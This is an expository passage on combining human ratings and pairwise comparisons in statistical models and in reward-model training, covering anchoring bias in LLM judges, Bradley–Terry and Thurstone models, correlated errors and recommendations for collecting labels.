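Some systems show a judge model its earlier scores, for example when it checks a revised answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a new score. Eight judge models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a particular score. That earlier score was a random number below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

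Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The note also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop.

This experiment tested the effect of earlier ratings on later ratings, not on later comparisons. If every earlier score lowers the judge model's opinion of an answer by the same amount, whether that score was high or low, neither answer gains an advantage in a comparison. Earlier ratings carry over into a comparison (the weight *w* in the earlier formula) only if a higher earlier score helps an answer more than a lower one.

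Evidence is mixed on whether an earlier score affects a language model's new score. For one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score whether the earlier one was 1 or 3.9. For one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points. If the same effect applied to two equally good answers with earlier scores of 1 and 3.9, the second would seem 0.77 points better.

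In the test with the summary, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores did not prevent the overall drop, so Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the warning did not work. But it reduced the effect of each extra point from 0.27 to about zero, which is what would matter for a comparison. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the effect to 0.51. These results come from one model and one text, so they are only a reason to test such warnings on comparisons.

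Earlier judgments can also change a choice between categories. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories, with and without an incorrect earlier label in the prompt. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 (10%) to the incorrect category when the label was included. It switched 4% when the prompt also included a warning to ignore earlier judgments. Choosing a category is more like making a comparison than giving a score is, but the label states the wrong answer directly, whereas two earlier scores only imply which item should win.

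*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes deliberately adding a scored example from the same category to a judge model's prompt to keep the model's scale steady. All four answers to a given prompt get the same example, so it should not directly favour one of them, whereas separate earlier scores for each answer could.

A direct test of whether earlier scores bias a comparison would give a judge model the same pair of answers with no scores, with scores of 6 and 4, and with those scores swapped. Showing the answers in both orders under each condition would separate the effect of the scores from position bias. Asking the model to score the answers after comparing them, with and without its verdict in the prompt, would measure how the verdict affects the scores.

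### From judge models to people

A judge model's ratings and comparisons can conflict even when the same model does both tasks and remembers nothing between them. A conflict between a person's ratings and comparisons therefore doesn't have to come from memory or fatigue. But we can't use the percentages for judge models to estimate how often people's judgments conflict, because a model's position bias and use of a rating scale depend on its training and the prompt.

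Similar results can also have different causes. Kapetanovic and colleagues compare their findings with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people saw a wheel stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. The size of the number clearly mattered for people, but for GPT-4.1 it mattered with one text and made almost no difference with another.

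Judge models may be more useful for designing experiments with people than for predicting their results. They can score and compare thousands of pairs cheaply, so researchers could use them to find pairs on which scores and comparisons seem likely to conflict. People could then score and compare those pairs, along with some chosen at random to check whether conflicts in the models' judgments predict conflicts in people's.

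## Statistical models that combine ratings and comparisons

Researchers who have both ratings and comparisons of the same items don't have to discard either. They can fit one model that gives each item a single latent quality, and look for the qualities that make all the answers together as likely as possible. The function they maximise, called a joint likelihood, is the product of a rating term and a comparison term:

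likelihood = ∏ P(rating | quality of the item) × ∏ P(winner | difference in quality)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of all the answers of that kind. The rating term can come from the threshold model described earlier, and the comparison term from Thurstone's model or the Bradley–Terry model.

Ana rated answers A and B 6 each, then picked A over B. If we treat her ratings as unrounded scores with an error of 1 point each, and the comparison as having a total error of 1 point, the qualities that best fit her two ratings and her choice are 6.38 for A and 5.62 for B. If she had rated both answers 3 and then picked A, they would be 3.38 and 2.62. The ratings determine the average of the two estimates, and the comparison separates them.

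Ratings also help to estimate the gap between items, but their influence depends on how precise they are. Suppose 10 people rate A and B, with averages of 4.6 and 4.4, and 30 other people compare them, with 21 choosing A. The errors are the same size as before. The standard error in the table is the typical size of an estimate's error.

| Evidence | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
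| Comparisons only | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The combined gap is close to the gap estimated from the comparisons because the comparisons are more precise here than the ratings. Comparisons contain no information about the items' overall level, so the midpoint stays at 4.5 and the final scores are about 4.73 and 4.27.

### A common scale for image quality

This example assumes that we know the comparison error in rating points. In practice, a model has to estimate how the two scales are related. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the average rating rises linearly with the latent quality that Thurstone's model estimates from comparisons. The slope of this line is used to convert one scale into the other.

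If one image is 1 unit better than another on this scale, 75% of people choose it, and if it is 2 units better, 91% do. The unit is called a just-objectionable difference, to distinguish it from the older just-noticeable difference. A blurred photograph and a grainy one look obviously different, but the gap between them on this scale is zero if people find them equally far from a perfect image.

Researchers can use the model to merge datasets. An image rated 4 out of 5 in one experiment might get a 2 in another that included better images or trained its raters differently. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used it to put two image collections on the same scale: TID2013, whose scores came from comparisons, and LIVE, whose scores came from ratings.

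Ratings can also replace comparisons between different content, such as the football clip and the interview in the earlier example. Even when a chain of comparisons links two images, errors build up along the chain. If each of nine links has an independent error of 0.2 units, the total error is 0.6 units. Rating each image gives a rough direct measure that limits this error.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the size of rating errors relative to comparison errors depended on the task and the dataset, though people judging images and videos generally confused items more often when rating them than when comparing them. In simulations based on the measured errors and times, comparisons gave better estimates on average than ratings for the same amount of time. They still recommend a small pilot study before choosing a method.

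Researchers can check the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cite earlier work on compressed video that found a slightly curved relationship, but *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) tested several curves and found that a straight line described the data well. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, replaces Thurstone's model with Bradley–Terry, which is faster to fit, and sets the scale so that a difference of 1 unit still means a 75% chance that the higher-scoring video is chosen.

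### Treating a rating as a comparison

Another approach treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) estimate this imaginary item's quality from the data. A favourable rating counts as a win for the rated item, and an unfavourable one as a loss. The model also assumes, before seeing any data, that extreme qualities are unlikely, which guarantees exactly one best solution. Fageot and colleagues prove that raising an item's rating can never lower its estimated quality relative to the imaginary item, and that changing one answer can shift the estimates only by a limited amount.

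In tests of the model on simulated data, a mix of ratings and comparisons beat either alone on the same budget when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Ratings are an efficient way to find out which items belong near the top, but they are poor at separating those items, many of which may already have the maximum score.

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* is a 2026 study of light fields, which are images that record a scene from many angles at once. People rated each image from 0 to −3 against a reference, and the researchers turned every pair of ratings into a vote for the higher-rated image, or half a vote each if the ratings were equal. They then collected real comparisons only for pairs that the ratings had left ambiguous. These comparisons refine the order within a rating category but can't move an image from one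 category to another.

Converting one person's ratings of ten images into pairwise votes produces 45 votes, but they contain only ten separate errors. If the person overrates one image by mistake, that mistake affects the nine votes that include that image. A model that treats the 45 votes as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

Other models keep the two kinds of data separate. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) describes one for grant review panels in which each judge scores the applications and privately ranks some of them. The model assumes that the scores and rankings have the same underlying order, but a judge's ranking may contradict that judge's scores. According to *Modeling Preferences* (2023), it was the first joint model of rankings and ratings that did not convert one into the other, but it can't handle pairwise comparisons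 or judges who see different sets of items.

Researchers can also decide in advance how much each kind of data should count. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which ranks language models, raises the comparison term to a power between 0 and 1 and the rating term to one minus that power, using 0.5 for both. Even with equal powers, if there are ten times as many comparisons as ratings and each answer is about equally informative, the comparisons have about ten times the influence. Equal powers give the same best-fitting estimates of quality as simply multiplying the two terms, except that any built-in pull towards average values becomes relatively stronger.

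### Choosing which question to ask next

A model that accepts both kinds of answer can also help choose the next question. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* does this for picking a fixed number of items from a large pool, such as the best 2 of 40 job applicants. Its method uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons that don't allow ties. After each answer, it updates its estimate of every item's quality, then chooses the question that should most reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, relative to the question's cost.

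An answer can change the estimates for items it did not involve. Suppose A has beaten B and C has beaten D. If B then beats C, A is probably better than D, though nobody has compared them. A later rating of B would change the estimates for all four.

Ratings also provide information about how good the whole pool is. Knowing that all 40 applicants are better than expected reduces uncertainty about each one but doesn't help to choose between them. An early version of the method counted this reduction as progress and therefore requested too many ratings. The final version excludes uncertainty that affects all items equally.

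The researchers tested the method in simulations with pools of 10 to 160 items and a budget of 4 units per item. A rating was right 75% of the time and used 1 unit, while a comparison was right 85% of the time and used 2 or 3 units. In the 40-applicant example, where a comparison used 3 units, the method used mostly ratings in the first half of the budget, then gradually moved to comparisons between applicants near the cut-off.

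Performance was measured by the shortfall in total quality between the chosen items and the best possible choice. Across 24 settings, the shortfall with ratings alone was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with a mix of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when a comparison cost 2 units. When the cost rose to 3, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mix. The value of combining the two therefore depends heavily on their relative cost.

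A much simpler rule, which spends half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons, did nearly as well as the adaptive method in some settings. The adaptive method beat it in 22 of the 24 settings, by up to 29%. The simple rule still relied on the same algorithm to choose which items to rate or compare. A more short-sighted method, which chooses each question based only on whether the answer could immediately improve the selection, did worse in 23 settings, with a shortfall up to 281% larger.

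The adaptive method was usually robust to wrong assumptions about the judges. In 16 of 18 tests, the shortfall changed by between −9% and +27%. In the other two, it grew by 41% and 74%. Judges in those tests were much more accurate than the method assumed, so it assigned high confidence to the first few good items too early and neglected the others. None of the tests involved real people or allowed a judge's earlier ratings to influence their comparisons.

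### Experts' judgments of Chinese paintings

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings combines ratings and comparisons from the same people. The 150 paintings were divided equally among flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five experts judged each category on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Altogether, they gave 3,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and made 45,900 comparisons, with ties allowed.

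The experts agreed with one another more when comparing items than when rating them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The table gives this result and several others from the same study.

| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
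|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W among five experts | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts (Kendall's tau) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Correlation between one expert's order and the whole panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |

Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons for each quality but received only one rating, so the difference in W doesn't mean that one comparison is that much more reliable than one rating. The fourth row is a fairer test because it sets one comparison against the order implied by two ratings. Comparisons still did better, though ties on the five-point scale may explain some of the difference. The advantage almost disappears with Kendall's tau, possibly because tau and Spearman's correlation treat ties differently.

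Comparisons also took about 15 times as long in total. Three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings and took roughly an hour and a half. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons and took about seven hours. These correlations measure stability, not accuracy, and the full panel includes the experts being compared with it. Still, they show that adding raters can be an alternative to comparisons that takes less time.

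Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the comparison format. But every expert had rated the paintings before comparing them, so greater familiarity may also have made the comparisons more consistent.

Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings mainly from the comparisons and the scale from a few of the ratings. For each category and quality, they chose as anchors three to six paintings that were rated around 2, 3 or 4 and on which the experts agreed most closely.

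They then used Elo, a scoring system from chess. Every painting starts at 1,500 points. When one painting beats another, it gains points and the other loses the same number, with a bigger change if the result was unexpected. Between two paintings on 1,500, the winner initially gains 16 points. After each pass through the comparisons, the method moves every anchor 15% of the way back to a target set by its rating. An anchor that has fallen to 1,800 from a target of 1,900 would return to 1,815. Finally, an S-shaped curve converts the points into scores between 1 and 5:

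score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(*mq* + *n*))

Here *q* is the painting's Elo score, and *m* and *n* are chosen to fit the anchors' average ratings.

As a check, the researchers repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. In this version, the probabilities that A wins, B wins or they tie are proportional to e^*a*, e^*b* and *v*e^((*a*+*b*)/2), where *v* measures how readily the experts call a tie. If *v* is 1 and the paintings are equally good, each result has a probability of one third.

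The two methods produced almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.995, and their scores differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors, the correlation rose to 0.999, but the average difference also rose, to 0.28 points. So the anchors helped set the scale, as intended, and had little effect on the order.

This close match shows that the choice of formula hardly matters. Both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, so their combined scores could match and still be wrong. The approach also leaves out most of the ratings, whereas a joint likelihood would use all 50 from each expert for each quality.

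Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can judge images. The model compared unlabelled paintings, and the researchers converted the results into scores and trained it to reproduce their order. The correlation between its ratings and the experts' combined scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on the model's own direct ratings raised it only to 0.557. The result was similar when the researchers used the experts' average ratings alone (0.621 against 0.482), a check on whether the combined scores had favoured a model trained by a similar method.

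### When the errors are not independent

Multiplying the rating term by the comparison term is correct only if the errors in the two tasks are independent, given the items' true qualities. Fageot and colleagues list this as the first assumption of their model. The assumption fails if Ana overrates an answer by mistake and is also more likely than other people to choose it in a comparison.

Carry-over breaks this assumption because her choice then depends partly on her earlier ratings. In the worked example above, a one-point gap in ratings affected the choice as much as half a point of real quality, so the errors in the two tasks would correlate at about 0.58.

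The effect on a combined estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose a rating and a comparison each give an estimate of the same gap with an error variance of 1, and the errors correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is

(1 + 1 + 2*r*) / 4 = (1 + *r*) / 2

If an item's rating and its comparisons each give an estimate of its quality with an error variance of 1, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of 0.5 when the errors are independent, but 0.75 when they correlate at 0.5. A model that assumes independence would give 0.5 in both cases. When the errors correlate at 0.5, its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only 89% of the time.

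Collecting answers from more people reduces the error, but the model still underestimates it. If 100 people do both tasks, the model's estimate of the variance is still two thirds of the true value. Their answers give an estimate only as precise as one from 67 people whose errors were independent.

Combining ratings and comparisons can even make an estimate worse. Suppose the rating has an error variance of 4, the comparison has an error variance of 1, and the errors correlate at 0.5. The best weight for the rating is then zero, but a model that assumes independent errors would give it 20% of the weight and calculate a combined variance of 0.8. The true variance would be 1.12, which is higher than that of the comparison alone.

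Errors in ratings and comparisons can also be correlated without any carry-over. If a model estimates what people in general prefer, one expert's unusual love of bold colour counts as an error, and it would affect both that expert's ratings and comparisons. There is reason to expect large correlations, because the ratings and comparisons made by players of Maze-Ball and Bug-Smasher matched far more often than they would if the errors were independent.

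The adaptive method is especially vulnerable to bias from earlier ratings if the same people provide both the ratings and the comparisons, because it tends to collect ratings first and then compare the items that were rated highly. Some of those items will have been rated highly by chance. Independent comparisons would reveal many of these errors, but comparisons biased by the earlier ratings would repeat them, and the model would count the repetition as new evidence.

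### Separate raters, extra terms and tests of fit

The simplest remedy is to randomly assign each person to only one task. This prevents carry-over and stops one person's tastes from affecting both kinds of data. With errors of the size in the first example, 100 people who rate and 100 others who compare would give a variance of 0.005, while 100 people who do both would give 0.0075. Both designs collect the same number of answers, but using separate groups requires twice as many people.

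Separate groups can still be biased in the same way, for example by an item's position on the page, so researchers should also shuffle the items for each person.

If the same people must do both tasks, the model can include the dependence between their ratings and their choices. One way is to add the carry-over term from the earlier formula, so that a choice depends on the person's own ratings as well as on the items' qualities. Another is to give each person their own deviation from the general opinion of each item, and let that deviation affect both tasks.

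These terms are hard to estimate if everyone rates first, because carry-over and personal taste both make people choose the item they rated higher. Including a group that compares without rating first helps separate the two, because that group has no carry-over. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that some models of comparisons allow answers to depend on each other, but that the extra parameters usually require more data.

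Researchers can get more accurate confidence intervals without modelling the dependence between a person's answers. They draw people at random from the study, allowing repeats, and keep each person's ratings and comparisons together. They then refit the model, and repeat the process many times to see how much the estimates vary. This accounts for correlated errors within a person, but it doesn't remove any bias from carry-over or correct the weight the model gives to each kind of answer.

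Before combining the data, it also helps to check whether ratings and comparisons measure the same quality. Suppose that, for Hsee's dictionaries, ratings put the larger, torn one 1 point behind the other, with a standard error of 0.3, and comparisons put it 0.5 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.25. An equally weighted average puts it 0.25 points behind, which describes neither how people rate the dictionaries nor how they choose between them.

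The two estimates differ by 1.5 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.3² + 0.25²), or 0.39. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers should report the two results separately. For a whole set of items, they can fit one model in which each item has the same quality in both tasks and another in which its quality can differ between tasks, then test whether the second fits significantly better.

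Passing such a test doesn't show that the errors are independent, because carry-over brings the two sets of answers closer together and makes a model with shared qualities appear to fit better. Comparing only similarly rated items, as in the light-field study, also makes the test weaker.

A more demanding test uses comparisons from new people who have not rated the items. Researchers can fit one model to the original comparisons alone and another to both the comparisons and the ratings, then check which better predicts the new people's choices. If including the ratings doesn't improve the predictions, the ratings contribute nothing to the order of the items, although they may still be needed to set the items' overall level.

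## What the findings mean for collecting preferences and training reward models

According to Lambert, developers commonly train reward models on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information about each answer. A developer could also train on the ratings, but each kind of judgment needs its own training loss, the number that training is meant to minimize.

### Two training losses

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error from ordinary regression:

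loss = (*s* − *x*)²

Here *x* is the rating a person gave an answer and *s* is the reward model's score for it. Bansal and colleagues used a version of this loss with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For comparisons, the usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

loss = log(1 + e^−*d*)

where *d* is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The loss is small when the preferred answer has a much higher score, and large when the order is wrong.

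Suppose a rater gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5. Converting these ratings to a comparison gives the label "A preferred". The label would be the same if B had received a 1. The table shows both cases for a reward model that currently gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 5.

| | B's rating is 5 | B's rating is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 1 | 5 |
| Label after conversion | A preferred | A preferred |
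| Regression loss for the two answers | 0 | 16 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Regression leaves the scores unchanged in the first case and lowers B's score sharply in the second. Bradley–Terry training widens the gap between the scores by the same amount in both cases, because the data no longer include the size of the difference between the ratings.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

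To test the two losses fairly, a researcher needs both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

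Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. If two people chose "slightly better" for one response and the third chose it for the other, the average rounded to zero, a tie that nobody had chosen. The researchers left these tied pairs out of training, along with pairs whose three most similar preferences were still far apart. About 7,100 of roughly 10,000 pairs remained.

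The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. The next table, calculated from the paper's percentages, includes the pairs whose preferences averaged to zero.

| Result for a pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Winner in both tasks | 66% |
| Tie in both tasks | 15% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 12% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 7% |

If one-sided ties count as disagreement, the agreement rate is at most 80%. It is somewhat lower if the first row contains strict reversals, but with a correlation of 0.90 there can be few of them. Under the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study.

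Several differences between the studies could explain this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same people did both tasks, saw both responses while rating, and followed detailed guidelines. The researchers had also removed the most disputed pairs. Everyone rated before comparing, so carry-over may have contributed too. We can't tell how much, because no group compared first.

The second response also had about the same advantage in both tasks. It got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first response, and won 41.6% of comparisons, against 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favoured what they had read last. If people did favour what they had read last, they might have made the same error separately in each task, or made it in the ratings and carried it over to the comparisons.

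### How the reward models performed

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher. They also tried two losses that use the strength of a preference, *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = log(1 + e^−(*d* − *m*))

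scaled loss = *m* × log(1 + e^−*d*)

The margin loss trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
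| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then the same ratings converted to comparisons | 92.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators supplied. They also conclude that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. Their reason is that training on one after the other gave the best result, while reusing the ratings as comparisons added nothing.

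These gaps are small, given that a score of 93% on about 3,000 tasks has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also reported whichever saved version of each model scored best on RewardBench itself. The gap between 92.7 and 93.0 is too small to be meaningful, and the gap between 92.9 and 93.7 is only weak evidence of a real difference.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that collected comparisons differ from ratings converted into comparisons. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and GPT-4 judged the results on three tests.

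| Test | GPT-4's task | Before training | Trained on collected comparisons | Trained on converted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compare two answers | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Compare two answers | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT-Bench | Rate from 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

The gap on AlpacaEval is more than three times its standard error. On MT-Bench, the only test on which GPT-4 gave ratings, the two versions scored nearly the same. That fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that training data looks better when the evaluation uses the same kind of judgment as the data, although these tests also use different prompts.

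A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores that are hard to interpret on their own, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. The best reward model in the study gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, the same range as the ratings, so a developer can use them to discard answers below a fixed score.

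*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls the strength-based losses ad hoc, because someone has to pick the values of *m* by hand and no model explains why a person would choose "slightly better" over "better". It proposes ordinal regression, which applies the threshold model for ratings to the difference between two answers' scores and learns the cuts from the data. If the cuts were at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and A's score was 1.5 higher than B's, a person would call A much better 38% of the time, better 24% and slightly better 20%. These add up to 82%, the Bradley–Terry chance that A wins.

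*JudgmentBench* (2026) supports using comparisons to rank outputs by quality. The researchers made outputs that differed in quality, and annotators either compared them or scored them against a rubric (a list of criteria). The resulting order correlated with the intended order at 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The better output won 66.9% of comparisons, and the equivalent figure for rubric scores was 54.2%. These percentages are a better guide than the correlations to the quality of a single training label. Rubric scores also differ from overall ratings, which can reflect flaws that none of the rubric's criteria cover.

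### Improvements of different sizes

Not knowing how much better one answer is than another does little harm if the aim is to rank answers to one prompt. It matters more when training improves some answers at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test cases through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

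They argue that comparisons can't show which of these trade-offs are worth making. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while another has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

The proof that this problem has no general solution uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

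The result applies only to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It shows that a method must sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that failure is common. A developer could settle the trade-off in the example with other kinds of comparison, by asking people to compare whole models or to say which of two improvements matters more.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two answers to different instructions fit its own instruction better. For summaries, people agreed on 62% of these comparisons, compared with 69% when both answers were to the same instruction. For conversations, the figures were 69% and 70%. Training that used these comparisons beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 for conversations. But judging that a joke fits its instruction better than a medical answer fits its own doesn't show which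 instruction the person considers more important.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a preference from how often people choose each answer. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair. A reward model can partly make up for that by learning from similar pairs, but it would still learn how sure people are rather than how much the difference matters to them.

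Whitfill and Slocum also object to ordinary ratings, because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these hypothetical amounts. They divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale, then trained models so that the difference between two answers' scores matched the stated amount.

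In the most direct test, two imaginary models differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, labellers compared the models' answers and stated amounts, then said which model they preferred overall. A choice counted as correct if the labeller liked that model at least as much as the other. Training on amounts favoured a correct model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases. In 12 of these, both choices counted as correct, so the labeller must have had no preference. In the other 36, training on amounts favoured the correct model 32 times.

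This is good evidence that amounts contain information that comparisons lack. But the same people stated the amounts and then chose between the models, so they may have added up their own figures to decide. Such carry-over would exaggerate the advantage of amounts.

The advantage was smaller with real labels and a full training run. Models trained on either kind of data ranked the right answer higher on about 51% of new pairs. When pairs with larger amounts counted for more, the model trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other scored 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the other won 3.8%, a difference of about ten wins on 500 prompts that could be chance.

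### Whether people can supply the size

The main objection to asking people how much better one answer is than another is that their numbers are too unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, as did the study of children who played Bug-Smasher, and both results support the objection. Whitfill and Slocum reply that their labellers judged two answers side by side and used money, a scale everyone knows. But Whitfill and Slocum did not ask anyone to price the same pair twice, so their study does not show whether the amounts are stable.

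They offer two other checks, both weak. First, they say Bradley–Terry requires the amounts to follow a bell-like curve, and the amounts did not. But that curve describes the error in judging one pair, not how gaps vary across pairs. Second, models trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on comparisons, but only the models trained on amounts had learned to predict them.

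Asking people how much better one response is can still be more useful than not asking, even if their answers are unstable. Suppose one model is better on a single prompt and another is better by 1 unit on each of two other prompts. People always identify the better response, but each size they state has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 units.

| Value of the single improvement | Better model | Counting wins finds it | Adding up stated sizes finds it |
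|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | The first | 0% | 81% |
| 1.5 units | The second | 100% | 56% |

Averaging five people's amounts would raise the last column to 97% and 63%. Which side of the dispute is right therefore depends on how much real improvements vary in size compared with the error in people's amounts, and nobody has measured both on the same AI outputs.

Averaging the dollar amounts people state doesn't help if those amounts barely change with the size of the benefit, as in the experiment on saving migrating birds. Labellers who price hundreds of pairs should be more sensitive to the size of the benefit, but $5 may still not mean five times the benefit of $1.

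### Choices in collecting labels

The table gives a recommendation for each choice in collecting labels. Some recommendations are based on a direct test that compared the alternatives. Others are inferences that apply results from other tasks, or from the arithmetic of error, to a case nobody has tested.

| Choice | Recommendation | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | Collect the comparisons for training before any ratings, or from other people | Inference | None for the order; more reading if people differ |
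| Earlier scores | Hide them during comparisons | Inference for people | Almost none |
| Ties | Allow them if the training loss can use them | Simulations and inference | Fewer pairs with a winner |
| Strength of preference | Ask for two or three levels | Direct test on one dataset | Probably less than 10% more time |
| Repeated items | Repeat about 330 comparisons, and some ratings | Inference from sampling error | About 17 hours for the comparisons |
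| Record of task order | Vary the order at random and publish it | Inference | Almost none |
| Evaluation | Use both ratings and comparisons | Direct test with a judge model, weaker evidence from people | Up to twice the work |

The advice to compare first is a precaution, because none of the experiments that varied the order of rating and comparing used chatbot answers. The experiments on gestures and cars found no clear effect on choices, but they could have missed a modest one. The experiment on charitable giving did find a clear effect, but the people in it were rating themselves. Comparing first protects the comparisons but not the ratings, so a developer who trains mainly on ratings should collect the ratings first.

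Having different people do the ratings and the comparisons keeps one task from influencing the other, but it doubles the reading. For 1,000 pairs with no answer in common, one group doing both tasks reads 2,000 answers, while two groups read 4,000 between them. Even with a single task, the number of judgments can be a poor measure of effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that, in training simulated agents, a fixed number of comparisons requires people to assess twice as many items as the same number of ratings.

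Hiding earlier scores removes the easiest way to copy them, and Wu's experiment on swapped choices suggests that people remember few of their judgments in detail. Hiding scores would not stop rating from changing what people look for. A delay between rating and comparing might, but no study has compared delays of different lengths. People would also have to come back, and their standards may shift in the meantime, so a delay makes most sense when the same few experts have to do both tasks.

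Whether to allow ties depends partly on whether the training loss can use them. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can't, so Bansal and colleagues had to discard nearly half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons before training. Wang and colleagues forced a choice, but 22% of their pairs still averaged to zero, which left no usable winner. Some versions of Bradley–Terry treat a tie as evidence that two answers are close, which makes better use of the labels.

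Ties may also be rarer with careful annotators. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, annotators who had passed a qualification round and took about three minutes per comparison called only 4.9% of pairs tied. But *HREF* also used different answers, so the annotators' care may not explain the low rate. An earlier rating, or an answer's position on the page, can also most easily decide the result when people are forced to choose between nearly equal answers.

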